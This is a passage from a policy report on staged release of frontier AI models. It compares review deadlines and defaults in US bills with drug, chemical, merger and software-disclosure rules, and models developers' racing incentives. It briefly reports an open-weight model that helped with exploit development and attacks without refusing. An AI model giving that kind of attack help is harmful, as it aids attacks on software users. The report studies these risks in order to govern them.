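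This bill goes further than Executive Order 14409, whose 30-day access period is voluntary. Its default protects developers from the kind of secret or endless review they feared in the summer, and it gives the NSA a strong reason to finish. But the bill concerns weapons of mass destruction and serious cyberattacks, for which *L* is largest and release by default is hardest to defend. The models that the NSA still does not understand after 60 days are also likely to be the difficult ones. Neither MeriTalk nor New Jersey 101.5 reports a stricter default for open-weight models, although the government could not withdraw the weights if it finished its review a week after their release.

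How much this matters depends on how often the NSA would miss the 60-day deadline. If it rarely did, the default would do little harm, and removing it would hardly burden developers. A sensible compromise would still let developers release hosted models if the NSA misses the deadline, but require a decision before they publish weights.

The default is less explicit in an older bill, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which Mitt Romney introduced with four colleagues. The bill would have created a safety review office in the Commerce Department. Before deploying a model, a developer would have had to evaluate it with a government-designed test and notify the office. Under section 5, the head of the office "may" then start a review, which must finish within 90 days of the office accepting the notice. The office can ban deployment if it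 finds insufficiently mitigated chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks and informs the developer within five days of completing the review.

The bill has no rule for a missed deadline. It forbids deploying a model only if the office has prohibited it, so release is the implied default when the office does not decide. The bill also does not expressly require the developer to wait during the 90 days, although the Commerce Secretary could set timelines by regulation.

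It is also unclear whether the office could ban a model after day 90. American courts usually let an agency act late unless the law specifies a consequence for lateness. In *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed the Labor Secretary to pursue misspent grant money after missing a 120-day deadline. If courts read the bill the same way, a developer could launch a model on day 91 and the office could ban it on day 100.

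The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, has no review deadline because it has no approval decision. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data or weights on request. They could not deploy a model unless they complied, and they would be fined at least $1 million for each day of violation.

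A developer that has answered every request can therefore deploy without waiting for a test result. But the bill does not define what taking part involves, or limit how often the department may ask for more material. An official could delay a launch with repeated requests, and the developer would have no appeal within the programme. The bill also gives the department 90 days to set up the programme, but does not postpone the ban on deployment to match. On a strict reading, nobody could comply until the programme existed, and a late start by the department would prolong a hold that Congress may never have intended.

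The Great American AI Act draft avoids the problem by leaving the release decision with the company. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, says developers would have to publish a report on each new frontier model before or when they deploy it. Those with more than $500 million in revenue would also have to hire a government-licensed auditor to check whether they follow their own safety framework and whether it is adequate. No official has to approve the launch, so a late decision can't delay it. An audit could reveal a bad decision afterwards, but nobody would have time to object beforehand if the developer published its report on launch day.

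| Bill | Deadline for review | If the authority is silent | Extension | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act (2026) | 30 days | Developer may deploy | Once, 30 days | None reported |
| 2024 U.S. Senate bill | 90 days from accepted notice | Developer may deploy, by implication | None | To the Commerce Secretary, who has 90 days |
| 2025 U.S. Senate bill | None | Developer may deploy if it has complied | Not applicable | None |
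| Great American AI Act draft | No government approval | Developer may deploy with its report | Not applicable | No approval decision to appeal |

Even the appeal in the table is slow, since a developer banned on day 95 that appealed at once could wait until day 185 for an answer, with the ban in force throughout. The 2024 bill also doesn't say what happens if the Commerce Secretary misses the 90-day deadline, so at that point its implied default changes from release to hold.

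None of these texts is close to becoming law. The 2024 bill lapsed when that Congress ended, and the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the unfinished bills will have to be reintroduced. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, the Frontier Act contains one part of the Great American AI Act draft. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan is reworking it and may proceed without her Republican co-author. Its sponsors still have time to consider what should happen after a missed deadline.

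### When the clock starts, and what pauses it

A review period can start when the developer sends its file, when the authority receives it, or when the authority accepts it as complete. The 2024 U.S. Senate bill starts the first review at acceptance but sets no deadline for accepting, so an office short of time could leave a notice unaccepted for a month and still finish its 90-day review on time. The bill starts a second review of a banned model when the office receives the request, a date that is harder to manipulate.

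Starting the clock when the file is received has the opposite weakness, because a developer can submit an almost empty one. The usual remedy is to publish a list of what the file must contain and set a short period for checking it. The authority might have five days to name any missing items, after which the file counts as complete. This would prevent developers from gaining time by omitting the hard parts and officials from raising a missing form late in the review.

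The law also has to define the event that requires a review. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), deploying a model does not include giving it to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it. This exception usefully lets outside testers work before any legal duty begins, but a company could describe a large commercial preview as an evaluation. The Glasswing partners used Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software, so giving them access would probably have counted as deployment. A cap on the number of organisations in an evaluation would make the boundary clearer.

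Under the American AI Security Act, a substantial modification requires another review, so a developer that made one every month could be under review almost all year. If no modification counted as substantial, a developer could submit a weak version for review and then deploy a strong one. A better rule would limit each approval to a particular version and give small changes a shorter review.

Suppose the authority asks a question on day 10 of a 30-day review and the developer takes 20 days to answer. If the clock keeps running, the answer arrives on the last day and the authority has no time to read it. If the clock stops while the question is open, the authority still has 20 days, and the review ends on day 50. But officials could stop the clock repeatedly by asking questions they do not need answered. The rules should therefore let them stop it only for a specific item on the published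 list or for a newly reported incident, and should cap the number of requests.

A government shutdown that closes the authority's office is a harder case. If the review deadline keeps running, every pending model would be released by default without review, but pausing it could let a political dispute delay every developer for weeks. Passing urgent cases to an agency that keeps working, as most national security staff do in a shutdown, seems better than either option.

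### Extensions and expiry

Some reviews need more time, for instance when testers discover a new capability in the last week. Someone other than the late reviewer should decide whether to grant an extension. An extension is useful only if somebody will use the time, so the person who grants it should have to name the unfinished test and say when it will end.

The American AI Security Act sensibly allows only one extension. If extensions were routine, it would be impossible to tell whether a review was running long because the model was hard to assess or because the office was slow. If the first period of 30 days is too short for most models, the legislature should lengthen it.

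A restriction on a model can also expire. An official might limit a model to approved users for 60 days, after which the limit lapses unless the authority renews it with fresh evidence. The developer then does not have to prove that an old worry has gone away. Expiry suits restrictions that officials impose on suspicion while they look for evidence. If testers have confirmed a danger, an expiry date is unsuitable because the model is released by default when the authority does not act in time. A rollback after a confirmed attack should last until the company has fixed the cause.

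Separately, a whole law can expire. The Department of Energy's testing programme in the 2025 bill would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The Great American AI Act draft would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for only three years. Such dates make legislators review a policy, but they also create a default. If Congress did nothing in the seventh year, the testing would stop, even if it had worked.

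An authority with enough reviewers rarely reaches its default, so funding affects all these rules. The Great American AI Act draft would authorise $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's testing centre from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget. It would also let the centre charge fees and pay technical experts more than ordinary federal salaries. Oddly, this draft does not require pre-release approval, yet it has the most generous funding for people who could do such reviews.

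### Who can suspend a default

If a reviewer finds something alarming on day 59 of 60 and no extension is left, somebody needs the power to stop a default release for a short time. Several proposals in Congress include such a power, although none is designed specifically for late reviews. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger, as part of the planned SAFE AI Act. The House's AI Kill Switch Act would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to Baeza Garcia's *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that a group of business leaders has also called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

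An official who is merely late will be tempted to use such a power to get another extension. So besides setting a short time limit and requiring court review, the law should state that an unfinished review is not an emergency and that the same evidence cannot justify a second order.

The power should also allow early release. Suppose attackers obtain a stolen model of similar strength and start using it against hospitals while the vetted model is on hold. Waiting for the committee would help the attackers, so a named official should be able to give the vetted model to hospital security teams early, under the safeguards of the vetted stage, without opening it to everyone else.

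### The invented policy with a full set of rules

The policy at the start already defaults to a hold if the company's committee misses either deadline. The table covers the remaining cases, with days counted from the start of each stage.

| Rule | Vetted stage to customer stage | Customer stage to public stage |
|---|---|---|
| Complete file due | Day 20 | Day 40 |
| Committee's deadline | Day 30 | Day 60 |
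| If the file is late | The deadline moves by as many days | The same |
| Extension | Once, by 7 days | Once, by 30 days |
| If the committee is still undecided | The board has 7 days | The board has 14 days |
| If the board does not decide | The model stays with the 50 | The model stays with customers |

The file has to include the finished log review, the outside testers' results and a list of open incidents. If the testers' report arrives on day 26 of the vetted stage, the committee has until day 36 to decide. It can extend that to day 43, after which the board has until day 50. The 50 organisations keep the model throughout, on the same terms.

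The extensions are shorter at the first step because opening the customer stage does less harm if the model turns out to be dangerous. If *L* is 100 at that step and 400 at the next, and the other numbers are as before, a hold is worthwhile for about 18 days at the first step and 73 at the second. If the file is complete, the committee and the board together can take at most 14 extra days at the first step and 44 at the second.

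The formula would allow default release at the first step, since the risk if the committee stays silent is 5.8%, below the limit of 9.1%. The company should still make a hold the default. The committee belongs to the company, so under default release the managers could open sales by cancelling a meeting, without anyone having to sign the decision. A hold would not trap the company, which can end it at any time by holding a vote.

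If a government office took over the committee's power, the developer could no longer end a hold by itself and would need more protection. Default release after the one extension would then be defensible at the first step, as long as the file was complete and the office kept the power to close the customer stage later. At the second step, the case should go to another body with its own deadline, and the model should stay available to customers in the meantime. If the developer also wanted to publish the weights, it should have to wait for an express decision, however late.

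The public stage has no deadline, but the outside testers can still fail to deliver their weekly results. After two weeks without results, the model should return to the customer stage until testing resumes. This rule puts pressure on the company, which pays the testers and can bring them back. If the rule applied after one missed week, a tester's illness could cut off every public user.

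## What do other fields show about deadlines and defaults?

Nobody has measured how often reviewers of AI models run late, or how much hurry affects their judgement. Other fields have worked with deadlines for decades, and some have changed their rules, so researchers can compare outcomes before and after. The table gives the American rules on medicines, chemicals and mergers, and Google's rule on software flaws.

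| Subject | Time limit | If it passes without a decision or a fix |
|---|---|---|
| First trial of a drug in people | 30 days | The trial may begin |
| Sale of a drug | Target of 6 or 10 months | The drug stays off the market |
| New chemicals, 1976 to 2016 | 90 days | The company may start production |
| New chemicals, since 2016 | 90 days | The company waits, and the agency refunds its fee |
| Large mergers | 30 days | The companies may merge |
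| Software flaws that Google reports | 90 days | Google publishes the flaw |

### Medicines

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States sends its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and may start after 30 days unless the FDA objects. To sell the drug, it needs the FDA's express approval, however long that takes. The default therefore gets stricter as more people are exposed. A first trial usually involves 20 to 100 closely watched volunteers, whereas a drug on sale may reach millions of patients. FDA staff normally examine the plans within the 30 days, so silence usually means they found no reason to stop the trial. In an office with a backlog, silence might only mean that nobody had examined the plans yet.

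The FDA has targets for how quickly it decides whether a drug can be marketed. A 1992 law let it charge companies fees if it reviewed their drugs on time. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* explains that the agency promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. No law forces it to meet a deadline, but tens of millions of dollars in fees depended on its record. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, a large gain for waiting patients.

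The targets also changed when the FDA makes its decisions. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) studied 1,034 new drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. It estimated the chance of approval in each month of review for a drug that was still waiting. For priority drugs with a six-month target, the chance was eight times as high in month six as in month four, then fell nearly twelvefold by month eight. There was no such peak before the targets existed. For ordinary drugs, the peak came in month 12 while the target was 12 months, and in month 10 after the target changed in 1997. The change in the target seems to be the only plausible reason the peak moved.

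The evidence that hurried approvals are also worse is more contested. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) reported that 14% of drugs approved shortly before the deadline later had a severe safety problem, against 3% of other drugs. They counted withdrawals and "black box" warnings, the strongest on an American drug label. The FDA replied that the data contained errors. Carpenter admitted that he had missed four or five warnings, but said the FDA had missed many as well. His revised figures, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, were 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of 226 others. That is about 13 drugs against 11, so a few disputed warnings can change the result a lot.

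The 2012 study used 337 drugs and controlled for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons. In their comment *Time Enough for Safety*, FDA analysts Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the study omitted obvious confounding variables and still contained clear errors. After they corrected the data and added those variables, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant.

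Later work is mostly consistent with Carpenter's. Downing and colleagues examined 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events, with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 3.1, according to PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*. Products approved near a deadline are probably somewhat less safe, but it is uncertain how much less safe they are and whether the hurry is the cause. Applications with problems may take longer to review and so end up near the deadline more often.

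Carpenter and colleagues suggest a plausible mechanism. Data from the FDA's advisory committees indicate that an approaching deadline cuts short the last part of the work, when staff settle the warnings on the label and the plan for managing risks. For an AI model, the equivalent terms are who may use which functions and with what safeguards. A reviewer could correctly judge that a model is fit for the next stage but get those terms wrong in the final week.

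The choice between default release and default hold depends partly on whether a missed deadline is a bad sign, and the same research offers some evidence on this. In Downing's data, drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of safety events. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues found a similar pattern in 260 newer drugs (*Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*). Where the review had taken more than 400 days, the FDA's first safety action came in about a sixth of the time, though the interval around that figure is very wide, from 3% to 73%. Both results still fit the assumption that reviewers take longer over products that turn out to be dangerous, and so favour a hold when the authority has not responded by the deadline.

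Regulators also hurry when they have no formal deadline. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that almost 19% of drug approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than twice the share of an average month. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States and before the Lunar New Year in Asia. None of these agencies seems to have a formal year-end target, and the FDA's own reporting year ends in September. Drugs approved in these periods later had more reports of serious harm than drugs approved at other times.

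Cohen and colleagues found no sign that the December drugs were harder to assess or that companies had timed their applications. They think officials want to finish pending work before the new year. They roughly estimate that the December surge causes 1,400 to 9,000 deaths a year, but they could not measure how many patients benefited from getting a drug sooner, so the surge may not be harmful overall. For AI, the finding suggests that abolishing a deadline may not prevent rushed decisions, because a company's safety committee would still know the date of the product launch.

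### Approval first, evidence later

Since 1992, the FDA has been able to approve a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, for instance that it shrinks tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. In return, the company must run a confirmatory trial while the drug is on sale. This *accelerated approval* closely resembles a staged release in which the developer opens a stage on condition that it delivers evidence later.

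In *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) counted 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021. Confirmatory trials were incomplete for 104 of them, and 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were between 5 and nearly 12 years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurers, had spent more than $18 billion in four years on the drugs with late trials.

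The figure of 35 in 104 understates the problem, because many of the other trials were not yet due. *Timing of Confirmatory Trials for Drugs Granted Accelerated Approval* (Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome, 2023) checked trials against the deadlines the FDA had set. HCPLive reports that of the 100 trials finished or due by September 2021, 54 were late. Half of the late trials had finished by then, typically a year after the deadline.

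About 13% of the 278 accelerated approvals ended in withdrawal, but the 278 include cases that were still unresolved. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* shows that the FDA had converted 139 approvals into ordinary ones, so about one in five resolved cases ended in withdrawal. Some companies withdraw a drug for commercial reasons, so not every withdrawal means that a trial failed. But half of the withdrawals in the programme's history came after January 2021, when the programme was under heavy criticism, which suggests that the FDA and the companies had earlier let doubtful approvals stand.

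Late trials are not a random sample either. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* followed 102 accelerated cancer approvals that the FDA eventually converted to full approval, and found that the most beneficial drugs tended to be converted soonest. Companies have good reason to publish favourable results quickly. Even a completed trial may provide weak evidence, because, as *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* notes, some confirmatory trials again measure a stand-in for patient benefit, such as tumour size.

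Congress tightened the rules in 2022. Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA* explains that some companies had not enrolled any patients, or even finalised the trial plan, more than a year after approval. The FDA can now require that the trial be under way before it approves the drug, and set conditions for how the company runs it. Companies must report progress every six months, according to RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists. The law also shortened the procedure for withdrawing a drug whose trial fails. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials* describes the old procedure as lengthy and the new one as more transparent, with a quick appeal.

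It is too early to know how well this works. Many confirmatory trials for drugs approved since the reform are still running, because companies have typically taken three and a half years from approval to finish one. The FDA had not published final guidance on the new rules by May 2026, according to Clinical Leader (2026).

The requirement that the trial start before approval is still easy to borrow. FDA's draft guidance *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* lists the effect of approval on enrolment among the factors the agency will consider, since patients who can get the drug from their own doctor have less reason to join a trial. AI developers face a similar problem, because security specialists no longer need to accept close monitoring to use a model once it is public. A release rule should therefore require that the log reviews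 and outside tests planned for the next stage be staffed and running before that stage opens.

### Chemicals: the default reversed

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required a company to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before making a new chemical. If the EPA did nothing, the company could go ahead. The company did not have to test the chemical first. The EPA could usually demand tests only after showing that the chemical might be dangerous, which was difficult without tests.

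In 2005, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported that only about 15% of the notices companies submitted for new chemicals contained any health or safety test data. The EPA had acted to reduce the risks of about 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals submitted to it. Its staff looked at the others, mostly by comparing them with similar known substances, but the EPA says it made a formal safety finding on only about a fifth of submissions. Default release saved time, but it also left companies with little reason to produce data, since the agency had less to object to when a notice contained no test results.

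Congress reversed the default in June 2016. The EPA must now either find that a chemical is unlikely to pose an unreasonable risk or restrict it before production can begin. If the agency misses the 90-day deadline, the company gets its fee back and keeps waiting. The fee has been in the tens of thousands of dollars, so a refund does little for a company with a product to sell and puts little pressure on the EPA.

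The new rule applied at once, including to notices already under review, and the number of pending cases rose to about 600 by early 2017, about twice the usual number. The agency then cleared much of that backlog, but the delays persisted. From 2017 to 2022, according to the GAO, the EPA finished fewer than 10% of its reviews within 90 days, partly because it had too few staff with the right skills. The EPA has also attached restrictions, such as limits on use or protective equipment for workers, to a much larger share of new chemicals than before.

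The effect on people's safety is harder to establish. More restrictions could mean that the EPA now catches dangers it used to miss, or that hurried staff add conditions when in doubt. Manufacturers argue that slow reviews keep older and sometimes worse chemicals in use. The same can happen with AI. GPT-6 Astra refused far more jailbreak attempts than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a long hold on Astra would have left users with Sol, which had weaker filters but was also less capable.

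Supporters of a default hold for AI should take the 2016 reform as a warning about timing. Congress changed what had to happen before a product could be sold, but the agency did not have enough staff to do it. An AI testing office with the budget of the present federal centre would probably do no better. A legislature that wants a hold should fund the reviewers first, then apply the rule only to new submissions.

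### Mergers: what happens when nobody has to notify

Before 1976, American companies could merge before the competition authorities reviewed the deal. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* recounts that rivals merged quietly, hoping their businesses would be too entangled to separate by the time anyone noticed. Congress responded with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which requires companies planning a large merger to notify the authorities and generally wait 30 days. If the authorities ask for more documents, the companies must wait until 30 days after supplying them. They may then merge unless a court stops them.

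This merger rule is a form of default release, but it is much safer than that sounds because the authorities can intervene. They can pause the waiting period with a request, and they can sue before or after the merger. The waiting period matters because suing afterward works badly, since a completed merger is hard to undo, much as a developer cannot recall published weights.

The best evidence concerns which mergers companies must report to the authorities in advance. *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* describes how the minimum deal size for notification rose from $15 million to $50 million in 2001, with later adjustments. The law against anticompetitive mergers still applied to smaller deals, but companies no longer had to report them beforehand. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) compared newly exempt deals with those that companies still had to report, before and after the change.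 This difference-in-differences design removes trends that affect both groups equally.

Investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, while mergers of that size between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes nearly all of the rise to companies responding to the weaker scrutiny. The waiting period had apparently deterred many mergers that the authorities never had to challenge, so a count of blocked deals would have badly understated its effect.

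Stapp (2019) points out in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* that a rise in mergers does not prove that customers were harmed. Wollmann's later research on American dialysis clinics partly answers this objection. He found that mergers exempt from notice escaped enforcement almost completely and led to worse care. He estimates that requiring notice of every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have brought benefits of about $2 billion at a cost of $10 million. Dialysis may be an unusually bad case, since patients need treatment several times a week and can't travel far for it.

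For AI rules, this evidence suggests worrying about the definition of a covered model at least as much as the length of the review. If a law covers models above a certain amount of training computation, developers have a reason to stay just below it or to call a new model a minor update. Developers should therefore notify the authority of smaller releases too, even if it reviews very few of them. A one-page notice takes little effort, and in dialysis the notice requirement accounted for most of the law's effect.

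### Software flaws: publication by default

Project Zero is a team at Google that looks for security flaws in widely used products, including other companies'. When it finds one, it gives the product's maker 90 days to release a fix (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the maker meets that deadline, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise it publishes them on day 90. Nobody at Google has to decide that a maker has been too slow, and a maker gains nothing by stalling.

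By the start of 2020, makers were fixing 97.7% of the reported flaws within the deadline, according to Security Magazine's *Google Announces Project Zero's Full 90 Day Disclosure Policy*. Google has no comparison group, so the figure doesn't show how many would have been as quick without a deadline. The makers were also mostly large companies with their own security staff. Maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched only 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November 2026, might well miss most deadlines, however firm. Publishing flaws in their software on day 90 would mainly help attackers.

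Google has revised the rule several times, each time because makers or users responded to it in a way that left people exposed.

- Until 2020, the team usually published as soon as a fix was out. It then switched to waiting the full 90 days whatever the date of the fix, so that makers would have time to repair flaws thoroughly and get users to update. A maker whose fix turned out to be incomplete got no new deadline.
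- In 2021, it added 30 days for users to install the fix before it published technical details, as ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* reported.
- Since July 2025, it has announced within about a week that it has reported a flaw, naming the maker and the product. Willis (2025), who posted the change for the team, explained that a fix in a chip or a driver protects nobody until the phone or computer maker passes it on and the user installs it.

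The 97.7% therefore measured only the maker's part of the work. Google still runs the early announcements as a trial. Google Project Zero's public list, *Reporting Transparency*, gives the product, the date of the report and the deadline. By its 3 November update, the list included flaws reported in late October 2026.

Two of these changes would suit staged release with almost no modification. If a developer repairs its filters and they fail again, it should not get a new review period. Outsiders should also know which models are under review and when each deadline falls, even if the tests are secret.

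### How far does this apply to AI?

Carpenter, who led the research on drug deadlines, and Ezell conclude in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that a simple form of approval regulation would suit frontier AI poorly. Regulators would struggle to define the product, nobody can yet describe the possible harms well enough to assign them probabilities, the risks may spread from one system to others, and many companies shape a model between training and use. Carpenter and Ezell recommend learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests.

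*Certified Safe (2024)* is more favourable and argues for seriously considering an approval system for frontier AI, but it says several preparations should be in place before such a system covers any model. It also points out that the FDA has already approved over 800 medical devices that use AI. The agency can test those devices against a stated medical purpose, whereas a general model may be used for tasks as different as writing poetry and searching for security flaws.

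The difference that matters most for choosing a default is that published model weights can be copied, so they stay in use indefinitely. If a drug proves harmful, the company stops making it, pharmacies stop selling it, and the existing pills run out or expire. A merger is hard to undo, but a court can try. Accelerated drug approval is therefore a precedent only for hosted models, which the developer can withdraw. Even for those, the drug record is discouraging, because the FDA had the power to withdraw approvals but was slow to use it.

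AI also advances much faster. At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would more than quadruple during a ten-month drug review. An AI review therefore has to be short, so more decisions fall close to the deadline. But many AI tests finish within days, while a confirmatory drug trial takes years, so AI developers have a much weaker excuse for submitting evidence late.

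A favourable review of an AI model is weaker evidence than a favourable drug trial, and it goes out of date sooner. A drug remains the same molecule after approval, but a developer can change a model's training, filters or tools in an afternoon, and users can connect it to software that no reviewer tried. Attackers also work hard to get round a model's safeguards, whereas patients do not usually try to make a drug poisonous.

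There are few AI models to learn from. Researchers still dispute how deadlines affect drug safety after studying more than 300 drugs. Suppose 15% of AI models approved near a deadline later caused serious trouble, compared with 5% of other models, as in Carpenter's corrected figures for drugs. A study would need about 140 models in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An office that reviewed 20 models a year, half of them near the deadline, would take 14 years to review that many, and by then the early models would have little in common with the late ones.

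An AI authority could learn faster by giving a random sample of finished reviews to a second team with no deadline and comparing the two teams' findings. If the second team regularly found dangers that the first had missed, the authority would know within months that its deadline was too short. Cohen and colleagues propose something similar for drugs, a "holding tank" in which some approvals from the busiest weeks get another review before they become final. An extra review is easier to arrange for a hosted model, which can stay limited to its current users for another week in the meantime.

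The findings about behaviour probably apply to AI better than the numbers do. Officials who must clear a queue will hurry before a deadline whether they are reviewing drugs or AI models, and companies will put off producing evidence once they are already selling. The 3.3-fold and 6.9-fold increases in the odds of safety problems were measured for drugs and should not be applied to AI.

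## Can one developer's staged release work if its rivals do not follow?

A developer that holds back a dangerous capability delays public access only until a rival releases an equivalent. A hold of one to three months can therefore work even if rivals do not follow, provided the developer has a lead of several months, but most of a one-year hold would probably be wasted. Rivals also affect whether a developer wants to hold a model back.

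### How long until a rival has an equal model?

The usual way to measure a lag is to find when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. Epoch AI reported in May that, across all capabilities, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026. Its estimate the previous October was about three months (*Open-weight models*).

The lag on hacking seems to be longer. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind. GLM-5.2 matched models four months older on short tasks that test single skills, but in long simulated attacks it matched only a model almost seven months older. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gave a similar figure for the newer GLM-5.3. The most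 recent general figures are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which measures the lag on the day the weights came out.

| Source | What it measured | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | Average of the best | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | Average of the best | 4 months |
| AISI, through most of 2025 | Hacking | Leading models | 6–10 months |
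| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

These figures could be wrong in either direction. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, concludes from a comparison with private benchmarks that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private benchmarks may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting companies that may degrade them. Raschka notes that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. A lag measured from public release therefore leaves out any time the closed model spent in a restricted stage.

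A hold keeps a capability from the public until the developer releases it or a rival releases an equivalent, whichever comes first. The first row below sets the rival's lag at two weeks, the gap between Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which sceptics consider equally capable.

| Rival's lag | 30-day hold | 90-day hold | One-year hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (GPT-5.5) | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
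| 64 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 30 days | 64 days | 64 days |
| 120 days (Epoch AI's average) | 30 days | 90 days | 120 days |
| 210 days (AISI's longest in July) | 30 days | 90 days | 210 days |

A 30-day hold would end before open-weight models caught up, at any lag in the table. But 30 days is too short for the 66-day process, described earlier, of finding and fixing a flaw and installing the patch, so the main benefit of such a hold is what the developer learns. With a four-month lag, a 90-day hold would also end before open models caught up, and defenders would have time to finish patching flaws found in the first 24 days. A one-year hold would extend those 24 days to 54, but for its last 245 days the developer would be turning away customers while anyone could download an equal model. With a seven-month lag, the last 155 days would still be wasted.

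A closed rival's safeguards can preserve the head start, as GPT-5.5's may have done, but safeguards on an open-weight rival hardly matter. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American test in which Kimi K3 helped with exploit development and attacks without refusing.

An open-weight model can also shorten the head start without matching the restricted model, because working out an attack from a published fix is easier than discovering the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes from six Firefox releases into working one-click attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. Users may therefore be at risk during the weeks they take to install a patch, even when the developer is well ahead.

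### Why two developers may both rush

Suppose two developers each choose between staging a release and rushing it. The invented payoffs below give A's result first and B's second.

| | B stages | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A stages** | 8, 8 | 2, 10 |
| **A rushes** | 10, 2 | 4, 4 |

If B stages, A gets 10 by rushing and 8 by staging. If B rushes, A gets 4 by rushing and 2 by staging. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. In this *prisoner's dilemma*, both rush and get 4, although each would get 8 if both staged.

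Rushing gains a developer 2 in either case, so an expected penalty above 2 makes staging the better choice. If an authority catches only half of violations, the fine has to exceed 4.

Customers can also punish a careless developer. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) gives a developer that ignores safety some chance of being found out, in which case nobody adopts its product and it earns nothing. Applied to these payoffs, a 20% chance of exposure cancels the advantage of rushing while the rival stages, because it lowers the expected payoff from rushing from 10 to 8, which staging also earns. If the rival is already rushing, the chance has to reach 50% to lower the expected payoff from 4 to 2, the payoff from staging. The chance has to be higher in this case because competition has already made the market less valuable, so the developer has less to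 lose.

Developers also face this choice repeatedly. If A rushes today and B responds by rushing every later release, A gains 2 now and loses 4 on each later release. Staging is then in A's interest as long as each release is worth at least a third as much as the one before. This requires each developer to see what the other did, and it fails if either believes the current release will decide the race.

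*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that racing would be a prisoner's dilemma if these payoffs were right, but disputes them. It argues that advocates of racing overestimate the prize and underestimate the dangers, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Suppose rushing alone endangers the developer itself, which lowers its payoff from 10 to 7. Each developer then does better to stage if its rival stages, but still does better to rush if its rival rushes. It should stage if it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will. In this version of the game, evidence about a rival's plans can change the outcome even without a fine.

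### Five developers and one mistake

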